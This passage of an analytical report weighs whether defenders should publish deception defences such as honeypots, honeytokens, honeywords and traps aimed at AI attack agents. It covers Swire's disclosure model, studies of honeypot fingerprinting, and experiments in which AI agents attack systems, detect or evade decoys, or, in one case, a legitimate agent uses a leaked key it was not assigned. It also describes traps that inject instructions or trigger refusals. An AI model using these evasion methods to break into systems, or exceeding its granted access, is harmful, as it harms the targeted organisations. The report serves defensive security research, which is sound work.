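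| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | An encryption method that outside experts can test |
| Military | High | Low | The position of hidden traps around a base |
| Information sharing | High | High | A flaw that many companies need to guard against |
| Public domain | Low | Low | Facts that both sides already know |

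Supporters of holding back say anti-agent traps fit Swire's military case. Swire thinks this case is most likely where defenders can reliably recognise each other and a chain of command can put better defences in place. A single company fits that description because its security team knows its colleagues and can order a change, but the thousands of organisations that might want to copy a trap do not. Swire expects disclosure to do more good for a scattered group like that, because nobody can reach all the friendly defenders without also reaching the attackers.

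In a 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire explains the value of secrecy using the example of a pit covered by leaves. A trespasser may fall in the first time, but one who survives will then walk round it and can tell others where it is. Secrecy is therefore most useful when every attack is like a first attack. How closely an attack resembles a first attack depends on how often attackers can try, what they learn each time, whether they share it with each other, and whether the defender can change the defence between attempts.

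Swire found secrecy weak by this test for most computer security. Suppose a program has twelve ways in, and its designer has rigged eleven of them to freeze the program permanently. Trying one would be a bad risk for an attacker with a single copy, but an attacker with many copies can try each way in turn.

### Many copies of one model

The value of keeping a trap secret depends first on how well it works against attackers who know nothing about it. Mantis, for example, stopped nearly all of the unwarned agents in its tests, so warning attackers could make it less effective. Warnings can make a large difference. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that attacking agents correctly identified 19 per cent of honeypots without guidance and 97 per cent with an explanation of known fingerprints.

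Supporters of holding back can argue that AI attackers have made first-time attacks common again. A model's weights do not change while it works, so a new copy does not remember what happened to the last one. Unless someone saves the lesson and passes it on, the thousandth copy meets a hidden trap much as the first did. Swire cited more than 10,000 attacks a month on the US military's computers as a reason to doubt such traps. AI attackers can make far more attempts than that, but the number counts for less against secrecy if each copy starts without knowledge of earlier attacks. Supporters can therefore also argue that a published write-up gives AI attackers knowledge they would otherwise lack.

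How much an attacker learns depends on the kind of trap. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera. Other attackers can see someone fall into a pit, but they may never notice a camera, even after many attacks. A honeytoken is more like the camera, because it alerts the defender and the intruder may notice nothing unusual. A trap that leads an agent into endless invented folders is more like the pit, because the agent's operator is left with a stalled agent, a bill and a log showing where it got stuck. Secrecy should therefore last longer for honeytokens than for traps that visibly disrupt an attack.

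A defender can reveal even a silent alarm by acting on it. If a company locks an intruder out minutes after they try a key, the intruder can guess that the key was fake. Swire describes how British intelligence faced this problem in the First World War, after it decoded a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British wanted the Americans to see the telegram without the Germans learning that their codes had been broken, so they made the leak appear to come from within the Mexican government.

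Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argues that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn. A defender who guesses too low will rely on a secret that attackers already have. Swire replies that this is often true, but that surveillance seems the one clear area where everything depends on keeping methods secret. This supports secrecy about honeytokens more than about traps in general.

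Attackers now also share what they learn more easily. Swire's interviews with security experts in 2001 suggested that news of an attack technique often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed scripts they did not understand and did not know what to do if a step failed, so secrecy had some practical value against them. An AI attacker can often work out why a step failed, and attackers can spread lessons quickly through shared attack frameworks. This makes publication more dangerous, but it also means that a secret lasts less time once an attacker discovers it independently.

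The last condition is whether the defender can change the trap. Swire imagines a defender who fills in old pits and digs new ones at random between attacks, so that even a perfect map from the last attack is useless. A company can change its fake keys in the same way. Replacing a trap that depends on a particular weakness in language models is harder, because finding another weakness takes research. The case for holding back is therefore strongest for traps of this second kind.

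A simple calculation can bring these conditions together. Suppose attackers choose targets at random, a share *a* of targets have the trap, and a share *s* of attackers know about it. If the trap catches a fraction *p* of attackers who do not know about it and *q* of those who do, the fraction of all attacks it catches is

*a* × [(1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × *q*].

As an invented example, suppose the trap catches 90 per cent of unaware attackers and 10 per cent of informed ones, and that 1 per cent of targets have it. While it is secret, it catches 0.9 per cent of all attacks. If publication informs half the attackers, 1.8 per cent of targets must have the trap for it to catch as many attacks as before, and if publication informs all of them, 9 per cent must have it.

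Publication can therefore help defenders as a group if it spreads the trap faster than awareness among attackers. A defender who already has the trap still loses unless readers suggest improvements, because its catch rate falls from 90 per cent to 50 or 10. Language models can make *s* rise suddenly. If most attackers use one model and its next version has learned about the trap, most attackers become informed when they upgrade.

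### Honeypots after their fingerprints became public

Researchers have been publishing ways to recognise honeypots for about two decades. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of honeypots and language models, describes a team that wrote 20 signatures for the default responses of open-source honeypots and used them to find more than 19,000 of them on the internet. Many operators had evidently kept the default settings, although other researchers found that changing them in Cowrie, a popular honeypot program, made it significantly harder to detect.

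Vetterl and Clayton (2018), in *Bitter Harvest*, traced a deeper problem to the standard software libraries that honeypot developers often use, which were never meant to behave exactly like the servers the honeypots imitate. They generated a huge number of test messages, compared how honeypots and real servers replied, and chose the messages that best separated the two. They then scanned most of the internet's IPv4 addresses and found 7,605 honeypots across nine implementations, identifying each with a single packet. For honeypots that imitate SSH, a common system for remote login, the false alarm rate and the rate of missed honeypots were each about 2 per cent.

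The researchers also found that 27 per cent of the SSH honeypots had gone without an update for 31 months, and that only 39 per cent included improvements from seven months earlier. Among 758 honeypots that ran Kippo, an older program, 546 could still be identified by a fingerprint that had been public for 44 months. Publication had informed attackers but had not led these operators to fix the flaw.

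Coordinated disclosure did not help much either. Vetterl and Clayton began notifying developers in March 2017, more than a year before they published, but by June 2018 the developers of Cowrie had resolved only one of the issues. Fixing the underlying problem required a new architecture rather than a small patch, and Vetterl and Clayton built a modified SSH server to show that this was feasible. They also found that their test messages left no meaningful entries in the honeypots' logs, so an operator would probably not notice an attacker using the same method. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Bitter Harvest* (2018), a blog post announcing the work, warned operators that "the bad guys might soon" find their honeypots too. *Counting Outdated Honeypots* (Vetterl, Clayton and Walden, 2019) reports that such scans, repeated over a year, still found thousands of honeypots.

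This record shows that publication can leave honeypots exposed for years, but not how much less they caught as a result. The scans counted honeypots that an attacker could recognise, whether or not any attacker did. Some developers were unconcerned. The company behind MTPot, a honeypot for catching the Mirai malware, for example, accepted the findings as vulnerabilities but thought the program still worked, because Mirai did not check for honeypots.

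OffSeq's *More Honeypot Fingerprinting Scans* reports that the operators of one set of honeypots saw attackers testing whether a system was a fake, but did not think it critical to hide. They mainly wanted to observe internet-wide scans, and a honeypot can be useful for that even if careful attackers avoid it. A company trying to catch a careful intruder in its own network has more reason to worry about its honeypots being recognised.

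### Honeytokens and the scanner

The record for fake AWS keys is shorter, but it includes a real intrusion. Thinkst, which sells decoys and also runs the free service Canarytokens.org, introduced these keys in *Canarytokens' new member* (2017) and shared some details of how it had built them. It later dealt with a gap in AWS's logs that could have let an attacker use a fake key without setting off the alarm. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes the fix, a second check for any use of a key that the logs had missed. Paying customers got the fix before users of the free service did.

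In February 2024 Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, a tool that searches for leaked passwords and keys, announced a way to recognise the free AWS honeytokens without setting them off. Ayrey (2024) explains in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* that the team had sampled about 500 honeytokens from public code. It added the method to TruffleHog, which is open source. Ayrey acknowledges that this makes the honeytokens less effective against attackers who use the tool, but gives two reasons for publishing. Defenders could now search their own systems for real keys without causing false alarms, and attackers would have discovered such a simple method anyway.

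Ayrey's post favours openness but withheld part of the information. Ayrey says that Thinkst's paid and self-hosted versions were protected against the technique, and that TruffleHog's developers were not trying to include the details needed to recognise the paid ones.

Fourteen months later, the intruder at Grafana Labs checked the stolen keys with TruffleHog. The check set off the alarm only because the fake key among them came from Thinkst's paid service. Grafana had first tried the free and open-source editions, and it switched to the paid one partly to get honeytokens that attackers could not detect.

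Both sides can cite this case. The published method gave an ordinary intruder a honeytoken detector, perhaps without the intruder knowing it was there. But defenders could read about the same weakness and choose a better product, as Grafana did. It is less clear how much Truffle Security's restraint mattered, since Thinkst may have protected the paid keys well enough without it. If the restraint helped, withholding a few details protected the paying customers, while the harm from publication fell on users of the free service.

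### The limits of secrecy

The history of fingerprinting also weakens the case for holding back, because many people found fingerprints without a defender's write-up and could have done so even if defenders had published nothing about their traps. Vetterl and Clayton compared honeypot programs with real servers, and Truffle Security built on another researcher's study of AWS keys in general. Vetterl and Clayton also cite a 2014 report that attackers were already running a command to expose the Kippo honeypot.

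Aitel (2004), a security researcher, criticised Swire's model on the Full Disclosure mailing list, pointing out that attackers can rehearse on their own copy of a program, so the first attack on a real target may follow thousands of trials. Aitel thought this undermined Swire's comparison with physical attacks.

Supporters of holding back can reply that Aitel's objection gives defenders a reason to withhold the program as well as the write-up, since an attacker cannot rehearse against a trap that exists only inside one company. This holds for custom traps, but a vendor with many customers cannot rely on it, because an attacker can become a customer. Not every attacker will go to that trouble, though, and those who rely on public detection tools may miss the traps. When Vetterl and Clayton checked the honeypots they had found against a public detection service run by Shodan, a search engine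 for internet-connected devices, it classified every one as a real system.

Withholding information also hurts small defenders most. Large companies can pay for better decoys, hire people to test them and exchange warnings with others in their industry, but small ones depend on free tools and public advice. In September 2026 Tracebit, which sells decoys, described new public guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and told readers that their first useful deployment could be a single honeytoken. If only trusted organisations could read such advice, many companies that need it would not get it.

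Defenders could instead share details in closed groups, as life scientists have sometimes done with dangerous research. Shostack points out that information moves more easily in public than through official sharing groups, and that nobody knows how well it moves among criminals. If criminals share information efficiently, a closed group may slow defenders more than attackers. A group large enough to include most small companies will also have trouble keeping a secret. Swire makes a similar point about software with millions of users, where a maker can hardly tell everyone who needs a fix without attackers finding out.

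But the evidence from Kippo suggests that publication does not reliably help small defenders either. The fingerprint had been public for 44 months, and most of the remaining operators had not acted. Some honeypot users got a better program because someone else maintained their software. Deutsche Telekom included Kippo in T-Pot, its collection of honeypots, in 2015 and replaced it with Cowrie in 2016. Maintenance like this can help operators who never read a write-up, and it does not require publishing a fingerprint.

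Holding back also comes too late for many existing traps. Nobody can withdraw the texts that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues released with CHeaT, or remove TruffleHog's detection method from every copy of its code. Deleting a post could draw attention to it. Defenders can still withhold new fingerprints and the positions of their own decoys, and they can delay describing a new trap until they have a replacement.

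## The case for publishing the design and keeping the particulars secret

One middle view is that defenders can publish how their decoys work as long as they keep secret which items are fake and where they put them. Those particulars serve as the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Researchers could review and copy the design freely, and an AI attacker that had learned it in training would still not know which stolen credentials to avoid.

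A set of decoys gives weaker protection than a cipher key. If a company hides 10 fake keys among 30 real ones, an intruder who picks a key at random gets a real one three times out of four. One real key is enough, so the intruder doesn't need to guess the full arrangement, which would be hopeless because there are about 850 million ways to choose which 10 of the 40 are fake. Secrecy makes each attempt risky but not impossible, so the middle view depends on how much of that risk remains once the design is public.

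### Honeywords

The clearest example is *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013), which proposed storing fake passwords beside each user's real one, so that a thief who steals the whole list cannot tell which to use.

A website normally stores a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file of hashes can guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. For some kinds of hash, a single graphics chip can try nearly three billion guesses per second. Once the thief has found a password, they can log in as the user, and the login looks normal.

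Under the honeyword scheme, the site stores *k* hashes for each user, and Juels and Rivest recommend 20. One belongs to the real password and the other 19 to honeywords. A separate server called the honeychecker stores the position of each user's real password in the list. The site keeps no record of that position, because a thief could steal it along with the hashes. If someone types a password that matches the thirteenth hash, the site sends the number 13 to the honeychecker. If the real password is at a different position, the person has typed a honeyword, probably from a stolen file, and the honeychecker raises an alarm. The site can then lock the account or let the intruder continue inside a honeypot.

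Juels and Rivest define the scheme's security by a game in which the thief has cracked all 20 hashes and must either pick one password or give up. They call a method of generating honeywords ε-flat if a thief who plays has at most an ε chance of winning. The lowest possible ε is 1/*k*, or 5 per cent for a list of 20, and the site then catches a thief who plays 95 per cent of the time. A thief who tries this on two users has a 1 in 400 chance of getting into both accounts unnoticed. If the thief also steals the honeychecker's numbers, the scheme no longer protects the site, but the site is no worse off than if it had never used honeywords.

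Even a much weaker version could be useful. Juels and Rivest suggest that a 25 per cent chance of catching each attempt could be enough to reveal that someone is exploiting a stolen file on a large scale. At that rate, a thief who tried ten accounts would escape notice only about 6 per cent of the time.

All this assumes that honeywords look like passwords people would choose. One way to make them is to change a few characters of the real password, but if the list contains "57\*flavors", "57\*flavrbn" and "57\*flavctz", anyone can see which is real. A thief can apply the same reasoning systematically by picking the password *x* with the highest value of

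*U*(*x*) / *G*(*x*),

where *U*(*x*) is the probability that a user would choose *x* and *G*(*x*) is the probability that the site's program would generate it. For example, when people put a one-digit number in a password, they choose 1 about half the time. If a site lists the same password with each of the ten possible digits, a thief who picks the 1 will be right about half the time, instead of one time in ten. Publishing the program tells the thief *G*, and earlier leaks of real passwords give a good idea of *U*.

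Juels and Rivest solve this with a method they call take-a-tail. The site adds three random digits to the password the user proposes, and makes honeywords by changing only those digits. The real ending is then as random as the fake ones, so knowing the method does not help the thief, but users have to remember three more digits.

Password reuse causes another problem. If a user has the same password on two sites and each site makes its own honeywords, a thief who steals both lists can look for the one password that appears in both. The real secret therefore has to be different at each site, as well as the decoys. Take-a-tail achieves this by having each site add its own random digits to the password. Keys to cloud services are usually unique already because the provider generates them at random.

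A public design also makes it easier to cause false alarms. Suppose a site makes 19 honeywords by changing the last two digits of the password. Someone who knows a user's real password, perhaps from a phishing email, then has a 19 per cent chance of hitting a honeyword with one guess. If the site resets every password after an alarm, a prankster could disrupt it for everyone. If the site varies the last three digits instead, the chance of a hit falls to about 2 per cent.

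### Decoys that resemble the real thing

The same reasoning applies to fake keys. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), a paper on detecting language model agents that leak credentials, gives a simple formula. If an intruder finds *m* real credentials and *k* honeytokens and picks one at random, the chance of picking a honeytoken is

*k* / (*m* + *k*).

If there are 30 real keys and 10 fake ones, an attacker who picks one at random has a 25 per cent chance of picking a fake. That chance can fall sharply if something shows which key is in use, such as a label on the tool that needs it.

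Attackers can also recognise honeytokens made from a template by their length, their opening characters or how random they look. The paper addresses this by measuring which character tends to follow which in real credentials, then generating fakes with the same patterns. It adds random noise to those statistics so that no single real credential has much influence on them. This limits what the generator can reveal about the real credentials but does not prove that the fakes are convincing, so the paper also tests whether statistical tools can distinguish the fakes from real credentials.

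*PHANTOM* (2026) argues that a honeytoken must also suit the organisation that plants it. A fake AWS key with a common region and a generic user name may have the right format, but a skilled intruder who has studied the company will notice it does not fit. Defenders can therefore share a generator, as long as each supplies its own private details.

This suggests publishing the generator instead of its output. Juels and Rivest warn against taking honeywords only from a published list, because the thief may have the same list. A defender who copies an item released with CHeaT runs a similar risk, since an attacker can search for the exact text. With a published generator, each defender can produce new items, and reviewers can still look for mistakes in the method, which are easy to make. For example, Juels and Rivest describe combining two ways of making honeywords, which works well in one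 order but would probably reveal the real password in the other.

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) applies a similar approach to software to defend against agents that search source code for flaws. Its system, RedHerring, inserts decoy flaws into the code, behind conditions that resemble ordinary input processing but take a lot of work to check. Each decoy has its own template, location and randomly generated numbers, so what an agent learns from one isn't enough to identify the next. An agent that knows the design can skip all code of this kind, but it will also miss real flaws. If it reports the decoys without testing them, its results will contain false alarms.

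Anti-agent traps often have no such key. Once developers have trained models to ignore planted instructions, changing the instructions' wording or location for each company may defeat a simple filter, but it does not make the models follow them again. The middle view therefore suits honeywords and honeytokens much better than a trap like Mantis.

### When an intruder can check a key

A thief with a list of honeywords can only test one by trying to log in. Honeytokens can be easier to check, as TruffleHog's detector for the free AWS ones showed. In *Calibrated Bait* (September 2026), the economist Joshua Gans models honeytokens that an intruder can pay to check before using. The price of a check affects whether an intruder risks using a key, checks it first or leaves it alone.

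A simplified illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an intruder finds a key and knows what share *q* of such keys are decoys. A real key is worth *G* = 100 to the intruder, and using a decoy costs *L* = 300, for example because the intruder loses access and has to start again. The intruder can also pay *c* for a check that is always right and that the defender cannot see. The average result of each choice is:

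- use the key unchecked: (1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L*
- check it, and use it only if it is real: (1 − *q*) × *G* − *c*
- leave it alone: 0

If the intruder can't check a key, using it is worthwhile while *q* is at most *G*/(*G* + *L*), or 25 per cent. If a check is available, the intruder uses keys unchecked only while the expected loss from a decoy, *q* × *L*, is also at most the cost of a check, *c*. When a check costs 80, this second limit on *q* is 26.7 per cent, so the 25 per cent limit still applies and the intruder doesn't check. If a published fingerprint cuts the cost to 20, the second limit falls to 6.7 per cent.

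The cheaper check also makes the intruder much harder to deter. If a check costs 80, any decoy share above 25 per cent is enough. If it costs 20, the intruder can check keys and profit from the real ones until decoys make up 80 per cent of the total. A company with 30 real keys would then need more than 120 decoys instead of just over 10.

In this example, a write-up does harm only if it brings the effort of a check below 75, the point at which checking becomes worthwhile for the intruder. A published design could therefore cut that effort from, for instance, 500 to 80 without changing what the intruder does. Publishing a fingerprint that takes one command to test would probably bring it well below 75. Attackers who share a tool can also share the work of devising a check.

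The number of alerts can mislead a defender about this. The table shows what would happen if 100 intruders each found one key and made the best choice.

| Cost of a check | Share of decoys | Intruder's best choice | Alerts | Real keys used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5% | Use unchecked | 5 | 95 |
| 80 | 20% | Use unchecked | 20 | 80 |
| 80 | 30% | Leave alone | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 5% | Use unchecked | 5 | 95 |
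| 20 | 20% | Check first | 0 | 80 |
| 20 | 30% | Check first | 0 | 70 |

When 30 per cent of the keys are decoys, the defender sees no alerts in either case, but in one the intruders have left and in the other they are using 70 real keys. If the decoys are easy to check and the defender raises their share from 5 to 20 per cent, alerts will drop from five to none, and the defender may think the attacks have stopped. Alerts can also rise simply because the defender has planted more decoys.

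An alert does not always mean an intruder. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested honeytokens on systems where some AI agents were attacking and another had legitimate work to do. In one trial, a legitimate agent running on a small model chose a key that appeared to have leaked instead of its assigned key, and the system cut off its access. The paper recommends treating the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding in ways that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block its own system used.

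The same experiments show why the share of decoys across a whole company can be the wrong figure for *q*. The attacking agent used a genuine leaked key when one was available and never requested a decoy. When a honeytoken replaced that key, the agent used it in 19 of 20 defended sessions. A decoy does little if it is not on the agent's path, so publishing the number of decoys reveals much less than publishing their locations.

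There is little evidence on the right share of decoys. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes an experiment in which students played bankers and could earn more by improperly referring customers to a private lender. Making 20 per cent of the listed loan requests fake was enough to detect all the misuse. But these were students in an exercise, and a professional intruder may have better ways to spot a fake.

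A defender also can't look up the values of *G*, *L* and *c*. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) criticises earlier game-theory models of honeypots for using abstract payoffs unconnected to financial losses or standard ratings of software flaws. The numbers in this example have the same weakness. *L* may be much lower than 300 for someone who runs cheap agents from a country where arrest is unlikely. If *L* were 100, intruders with no way to check keys would keep using them until half were decoys.

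### Announcing decoys without saying where they are

Decoys can also protect people who have none, if attackers know that decoys are common but cannot tell who has them. Economists have studied this effect with Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car. Police switch it on after the owner reports the car stolen and follow the signal. Thieves cannot tell from the outside which cars have one.

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available in the United States. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other causes may have contributed, but the study estimates that in central cities every three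 Lojack transmitters prevented about one theft a year.

Less than 10 per cent of Lojack's benefit went to the car's owner and insurer. The rest went to other people, because a thief who fears a hidden transmitter has reason to avoid every car. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of an extra transmitter was 15 times its cost. They therefore expect people to buy too few, and companies may likewise use too few decoys if they consider only their own safety.

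Protecting a small share of cars can have a large effect because professional thieves steal many. If 2 per cent of cars have a transmitter, a workshop that takes in 100 stolen cars has an 87 per cent chance of receiving at least one with a transmitter, and the transmitter's signal can lead police to the whole operation. Lojack helped to break up 53 such workshops in Los Angeles. Similarly, a group that breaks into 100 companies is likely to set off an alarm somewhere even if only 2 per cent have a honeytoken the group would use. This helps the other companies only if the alarm leads to an arrest, or if the company that detects the group warns them.

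Thieves who know which cars are protected can steal others instead, as happened in Mexico. Lojack's Mexican distributor agreed to supply only Ford, which put the transmitter in certain new models in certain states, and dealers ran large campaigns to publicise which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of the protected cars fell by about 55 per cent. But most of those thefts moved to unprotected cars in neighbouring states, especially the same models sold there without Lojack. Thefts of unprotected cars in the states with Lojack did not change significantly.

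The two cases support announcing that decoys are in use while keeping their locations secret. They also show that a single defender may prefer to announce that it uses them itself. Ford's customers gained from the publicity, and a company that announces its own use of decoys, as Grafana Labs did, may likewise send intruders to other companies. Those companies would gain more from a general announcement that many organisations use decoys, without saying which.

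A defender may not have to maintain the full number of decoys to deter intruders. In Mexico, owners had to pay for the tracking service after the first year. By the time the cars were three years old, only 40 per cent still had it, but thieves avoided cars of that age about as much as new ones. Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that even lower coverage might have had the same effect.

Lojack had advantages that honeytokens may lack. A thief could not spot the transmitter from outside the car, and it sent no signal until police switched it on. A thief who was caught could also go to prison. If an intruder can easily check whether a key is a decoy and risks only a lost connection, the fear of decoys will be weaker and will give others less protection.

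Some defenders expect AI attackers to react to this uncertainty. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) quotes advice that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI recommended honeytokens because an agent would have to consider whether a key would work or set off an alert, and said that "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker". Cox writes for Tracebit, which sells decoys. The advice assumes that the agent knows about honeytokens, so a write-up that reaches its training data could help the defender here.

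### The Gingerbread House

The "Gingerbread House" defence, which Roh and colleagues tested against ARTEX, raises an alarm and also moves the attacker to an isolated copy of the application. More of its protection might therefore survive publication.

The plan for each application lists the decoys and up to ten places where an attack is likely. Writing each plan took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2. The router, a fixed program, marks a visitor as suspect after a burst of requests for missing pages or a request that looks like an attack. It confirms the visitor as an attacker after a clearer sign, such as an attack on a listed place. It then sends that request and all the visitor's later ones to the copy.

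Under the middle view, the defender would publish the router and its rules but keep each application's plan secret. The attacker would then know that some requests lead to the copy, but not which. If the plan lists the real flaw's location, knowing the rules would not help much, because the router diverts the first recognisable attack on that spot before it reaches the real application. The attacker cannot check silently, as in the example with keys, because the test would expose them.

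However, the plans for the first set of test applications listed the vulnerable part of the program in only 22 of 39 cases. When the list missed the flaw, the defence depended on ARTEX revealing itself in some other way. ARTEX had succeeded without the defence and had a valid run with it on 15 tasks, and the list missed the flaw in six of these. In all six, ARTEX opened a decoy or attacked another listed place before it could do any damage. In one, it had first sent 31,409 requests to a page that did not exist. An attacker who knew the design could send fewer requests and avoid pages that looked too convenient, and might then reach the real flaw.

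A different attacker, Claude Opus 4.8 working as a single agent, compromised 26 of 40 undefended applications and 5 of 40 protected by the basic version of the defence. The researchers had designed the defence using observations of this attacker on the same tasks, which should have favoured the defender. With extra router rules and new decoys added during the attack, Opus compromised 1 of 40, but the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Opus never reported a planted secret as real in 80 defended runs, whereas ARTEX often did. The agents used different models, software and instructions, so it is hard to say why.

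Changing identity is probably the best option for an attacker who knows the design. Roh and colleagues gave each attacker its own connection to the application, so the router could always match requests to attackers. On the open internet, it would have to identify visitors by their address or login session, and an attacker who changed these would look like a new visitor. The attacker could use one address to find out which pages trigger the router, and another for the real attack. The defender could write a new plan with little effort, but the real flaw would still be in the same place.

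The plan may also be easier to guess than a cipher key, because a key is random and the plan follows from the application's source code. If the application is open source, an attacker can ask a similar model to list the same likely targets, perhaps for about the same $2. The list might not match exactly, but it could show which places to avoid. This would be harder with a company's private application, because the attacker would not have the code. Random names and fake values make the decoys less predictable, but they don't hide the places where an attack is most likely.

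Attackers could also learn to recognise the copy. Its answers are slow, and in seven runs an attacker that had broken in could see the telltale component names. ARTEX became suspicious of one fake service because it returned the same secret whatever ARTEX asked it to connect to. An attacker that recognises the copy still cannot get back to the real application while it keeps the same identity, but it has reason to discard the false secrets and try again under another.

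As with honeywords, someone who knows the design could use it against ordinary users. An attacker who found a decoy page could post a link to it, and the router would send anyone who clicked to the fake application. In 117 test runs, the router never sent the automated visitor that followed ordinary links there, but that visitor did not log in, search or upload files, and nobody was trying to trick it. Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way to release users the router has confirmed by mistake.

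Roh and colleagues did not compare the copy with simply blocking the same requests, so it is also unclear how much the copy adds. Blocked attackers know immediately that the defender has noticed them, while the copy can keep them busy with false results. An attacker who knows to look for the copy would lose less time there, so publication might remove much of the copy's advantage over blocking.

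## Does an attacker who knows about the traps do better?

The argument over publishing defences depends on how much a write-up helps the attackers who read it. Several teams have tested this by comparing ordinary attackers with ones that know decoys may be present, how they work or how to recognise them. The results vary widely with what the attackers know. They also depend on what the researchers measure, because an attacker can recognise more decoys and still break into fewer machines if it starts avoiding real ones too.

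### Knowing that decoys exist

The main evidence about human attackers comes from the Tularosa study of 130 professional red-teamers (people hired to attack their employers' or clients' own systems). Some participants faced decoys and others did not, and within each group the researchers warned some people that they might meet deception. This design separates the effect of the warning from the effect of the decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues, who summarise the results, write that the warned participants made less progress and spent more effort, even when they could not reliably tell which machines were fake. Anyone who suspects every machine has to check each one before relying on it, which takes time even if there are no decoys.

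AI attackers seem to react in a similar way. In June 2026 Tracebit published a test in which ten leading models attacked a mock company account on AWS. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports 951 runs and an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator privileges. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* reports that just telling the agents that deception might be present cut the rate of full compromise from 20 per cent to 3 per cent. In a full compromise, the agent takes control of the whole account and leaves itself a way back in.

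Tracebit has a strong interest in this result. When it announced the research, it called AI attackers an "existential threat" to a company like itself, because customers were asking whether decoys still worked against them. The drop is large, though, and it is in the same direction as the result of the Tularosa study, which had human participants.

On this measure, the warning helped the defender. But Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, points out that defenders cannot use this effect, because they don't write the prompts that attackers give their agents. An attacker who has read Tracebit's results has good reason to leave the warning out. Attackers have less control over what a model learned in training, so publishing that decoys are in use could still help the defender a little.

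Caution could also benefit some attackers in ways that a compromise rate does not measure. A spy who wants to stay in a network for months may prefer an agent that does less and sets off fewer alarms, even if it achieves full compromise less often.

In a smaller test, Cordeiro and colleagues asked agents to choose their next step from a report on a network, then told them that the report included honeypots and asked again. Agents with no other information about honeypots decided to avoid 183 of the 795 targets they had first chosen to attack (23 per cent). Agents that also had information on how to recognise honeypots decided to avoid 40 per cent of theirs. The targets included real services as well as honeypots, so some of this caution may have made the attacker miss a way in.

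### Knowing how the traps work

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, who published their CHeaT traps in full, also tested what happens when the attacker has read about them.

Four of their 15 techniques are "cloaks", which hide things from the agent. A defender can plant a false all-clear, give false version numbers, leave a trail of clues that leads away from the real target, or use special characters that make text look different to a model than to a person.

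Two techniques expose the agent. One is a lure so obvious that a skilled human would leave it alone, such as a link whose address identifies it as a trap. The other is a honeytoken containing special characters that a model copies differently from a human, so the defender can tell whether a model or a human used it.

The remaining nine stall or stop the agent. Some give it many false leads, overload it with long output, send it in circles between files, or confuse it with token mines. Others trigger the model's safety training so that it refuses to continue, replace its instructions, make it waste time guessing passwords, or get it to run the defender's code, either on the target or on the attacker's own machine. Only one of the 15 techniques needs prompt injection. Eleven rely on false information, which the researchers expect to remain hard to resist however large models become.

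The researchers first tested the traps on unwarned agents, using three attack tools and four models from 2024. The average defence success rate was between 55 and 68 per cent, depending on the model. A trap based on false information counted as a success if the falsehood entered the agent's notes, whether or not the attack failed. The researchers then tested whole attacks by planting ten traps in each of 11 practice machines and attacking the machines with PentestGPT, an attack tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent solved all the easy machines and some of the medium ones when there were no traps, but with the traps in place it did not find even the first way in during any of the 33 runs.

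The researchers then gave the same agent different kinds of help against individual traps. In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of genuine items the agent wrongly avoided.

| Help given to the attacker | Traps recognised | False-positive rate | Defence success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83.9% |
| A warning and relevant excerpts from the paper | 6.5% | 8.8% | 78.1% |
| A warning and examples of similar traps | 10.6% | 8.1% | 74.0% |
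| Instructions that describe the techniques and say to avoid them | 98.7% | 94.1% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on examples, half of them with traps | 81.8% | 49.2% | 10.7% |
| A majority vote of all the detection methods | 82.5% | 25.1% | 14.2% |

Of these, giving the agent excerpts is the closest to having it look up a write-up while it works, and the excerpts helped very little. Even with the explanation in front of it, the agent flagged a smaller share of the traps (6.5 per cent) than of the genuine items (8.8 per cent).

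Direct instructions had the opposite effect. The defence success rate was only 1 per cent, because the agent avoided almost everything, including 94 per cent of genuine items. It could hardly attack anything, so avoiding the traps was no use to the attacker.

The last two methods are more worrying for defenders. Fine-tuning and voting both let the agent recognise about four traps in five, and voting did so while rejecting only a quarter of the genuine items. The researchers answer that an intruder will meet more than one trap. If each trap has a 14.19 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is

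1 − (1 − 0.1419)¹⁰ ≈ 0.78.

The defender would therefore still succeed 78 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the traps work independently, but an agent that has learned to spot one false log entry will probably spot the next. It also assumes that the defender needs only one trap to work, which is too optimistic if that trap only delays the agent.

The agent that voted had a 22 per cent chance of getting past ten traps, whereas an unwarned agent had practically none by the same calculation. But the voting agent's false alarms reduce that advantage. If an attack needs four particular genuine clues, an agent that rejects a quarter of genuine clues will accept all four only about 32 per cent of the time. False alarms would matter less in a system with many ways in, because the agent could miss several and still find another.

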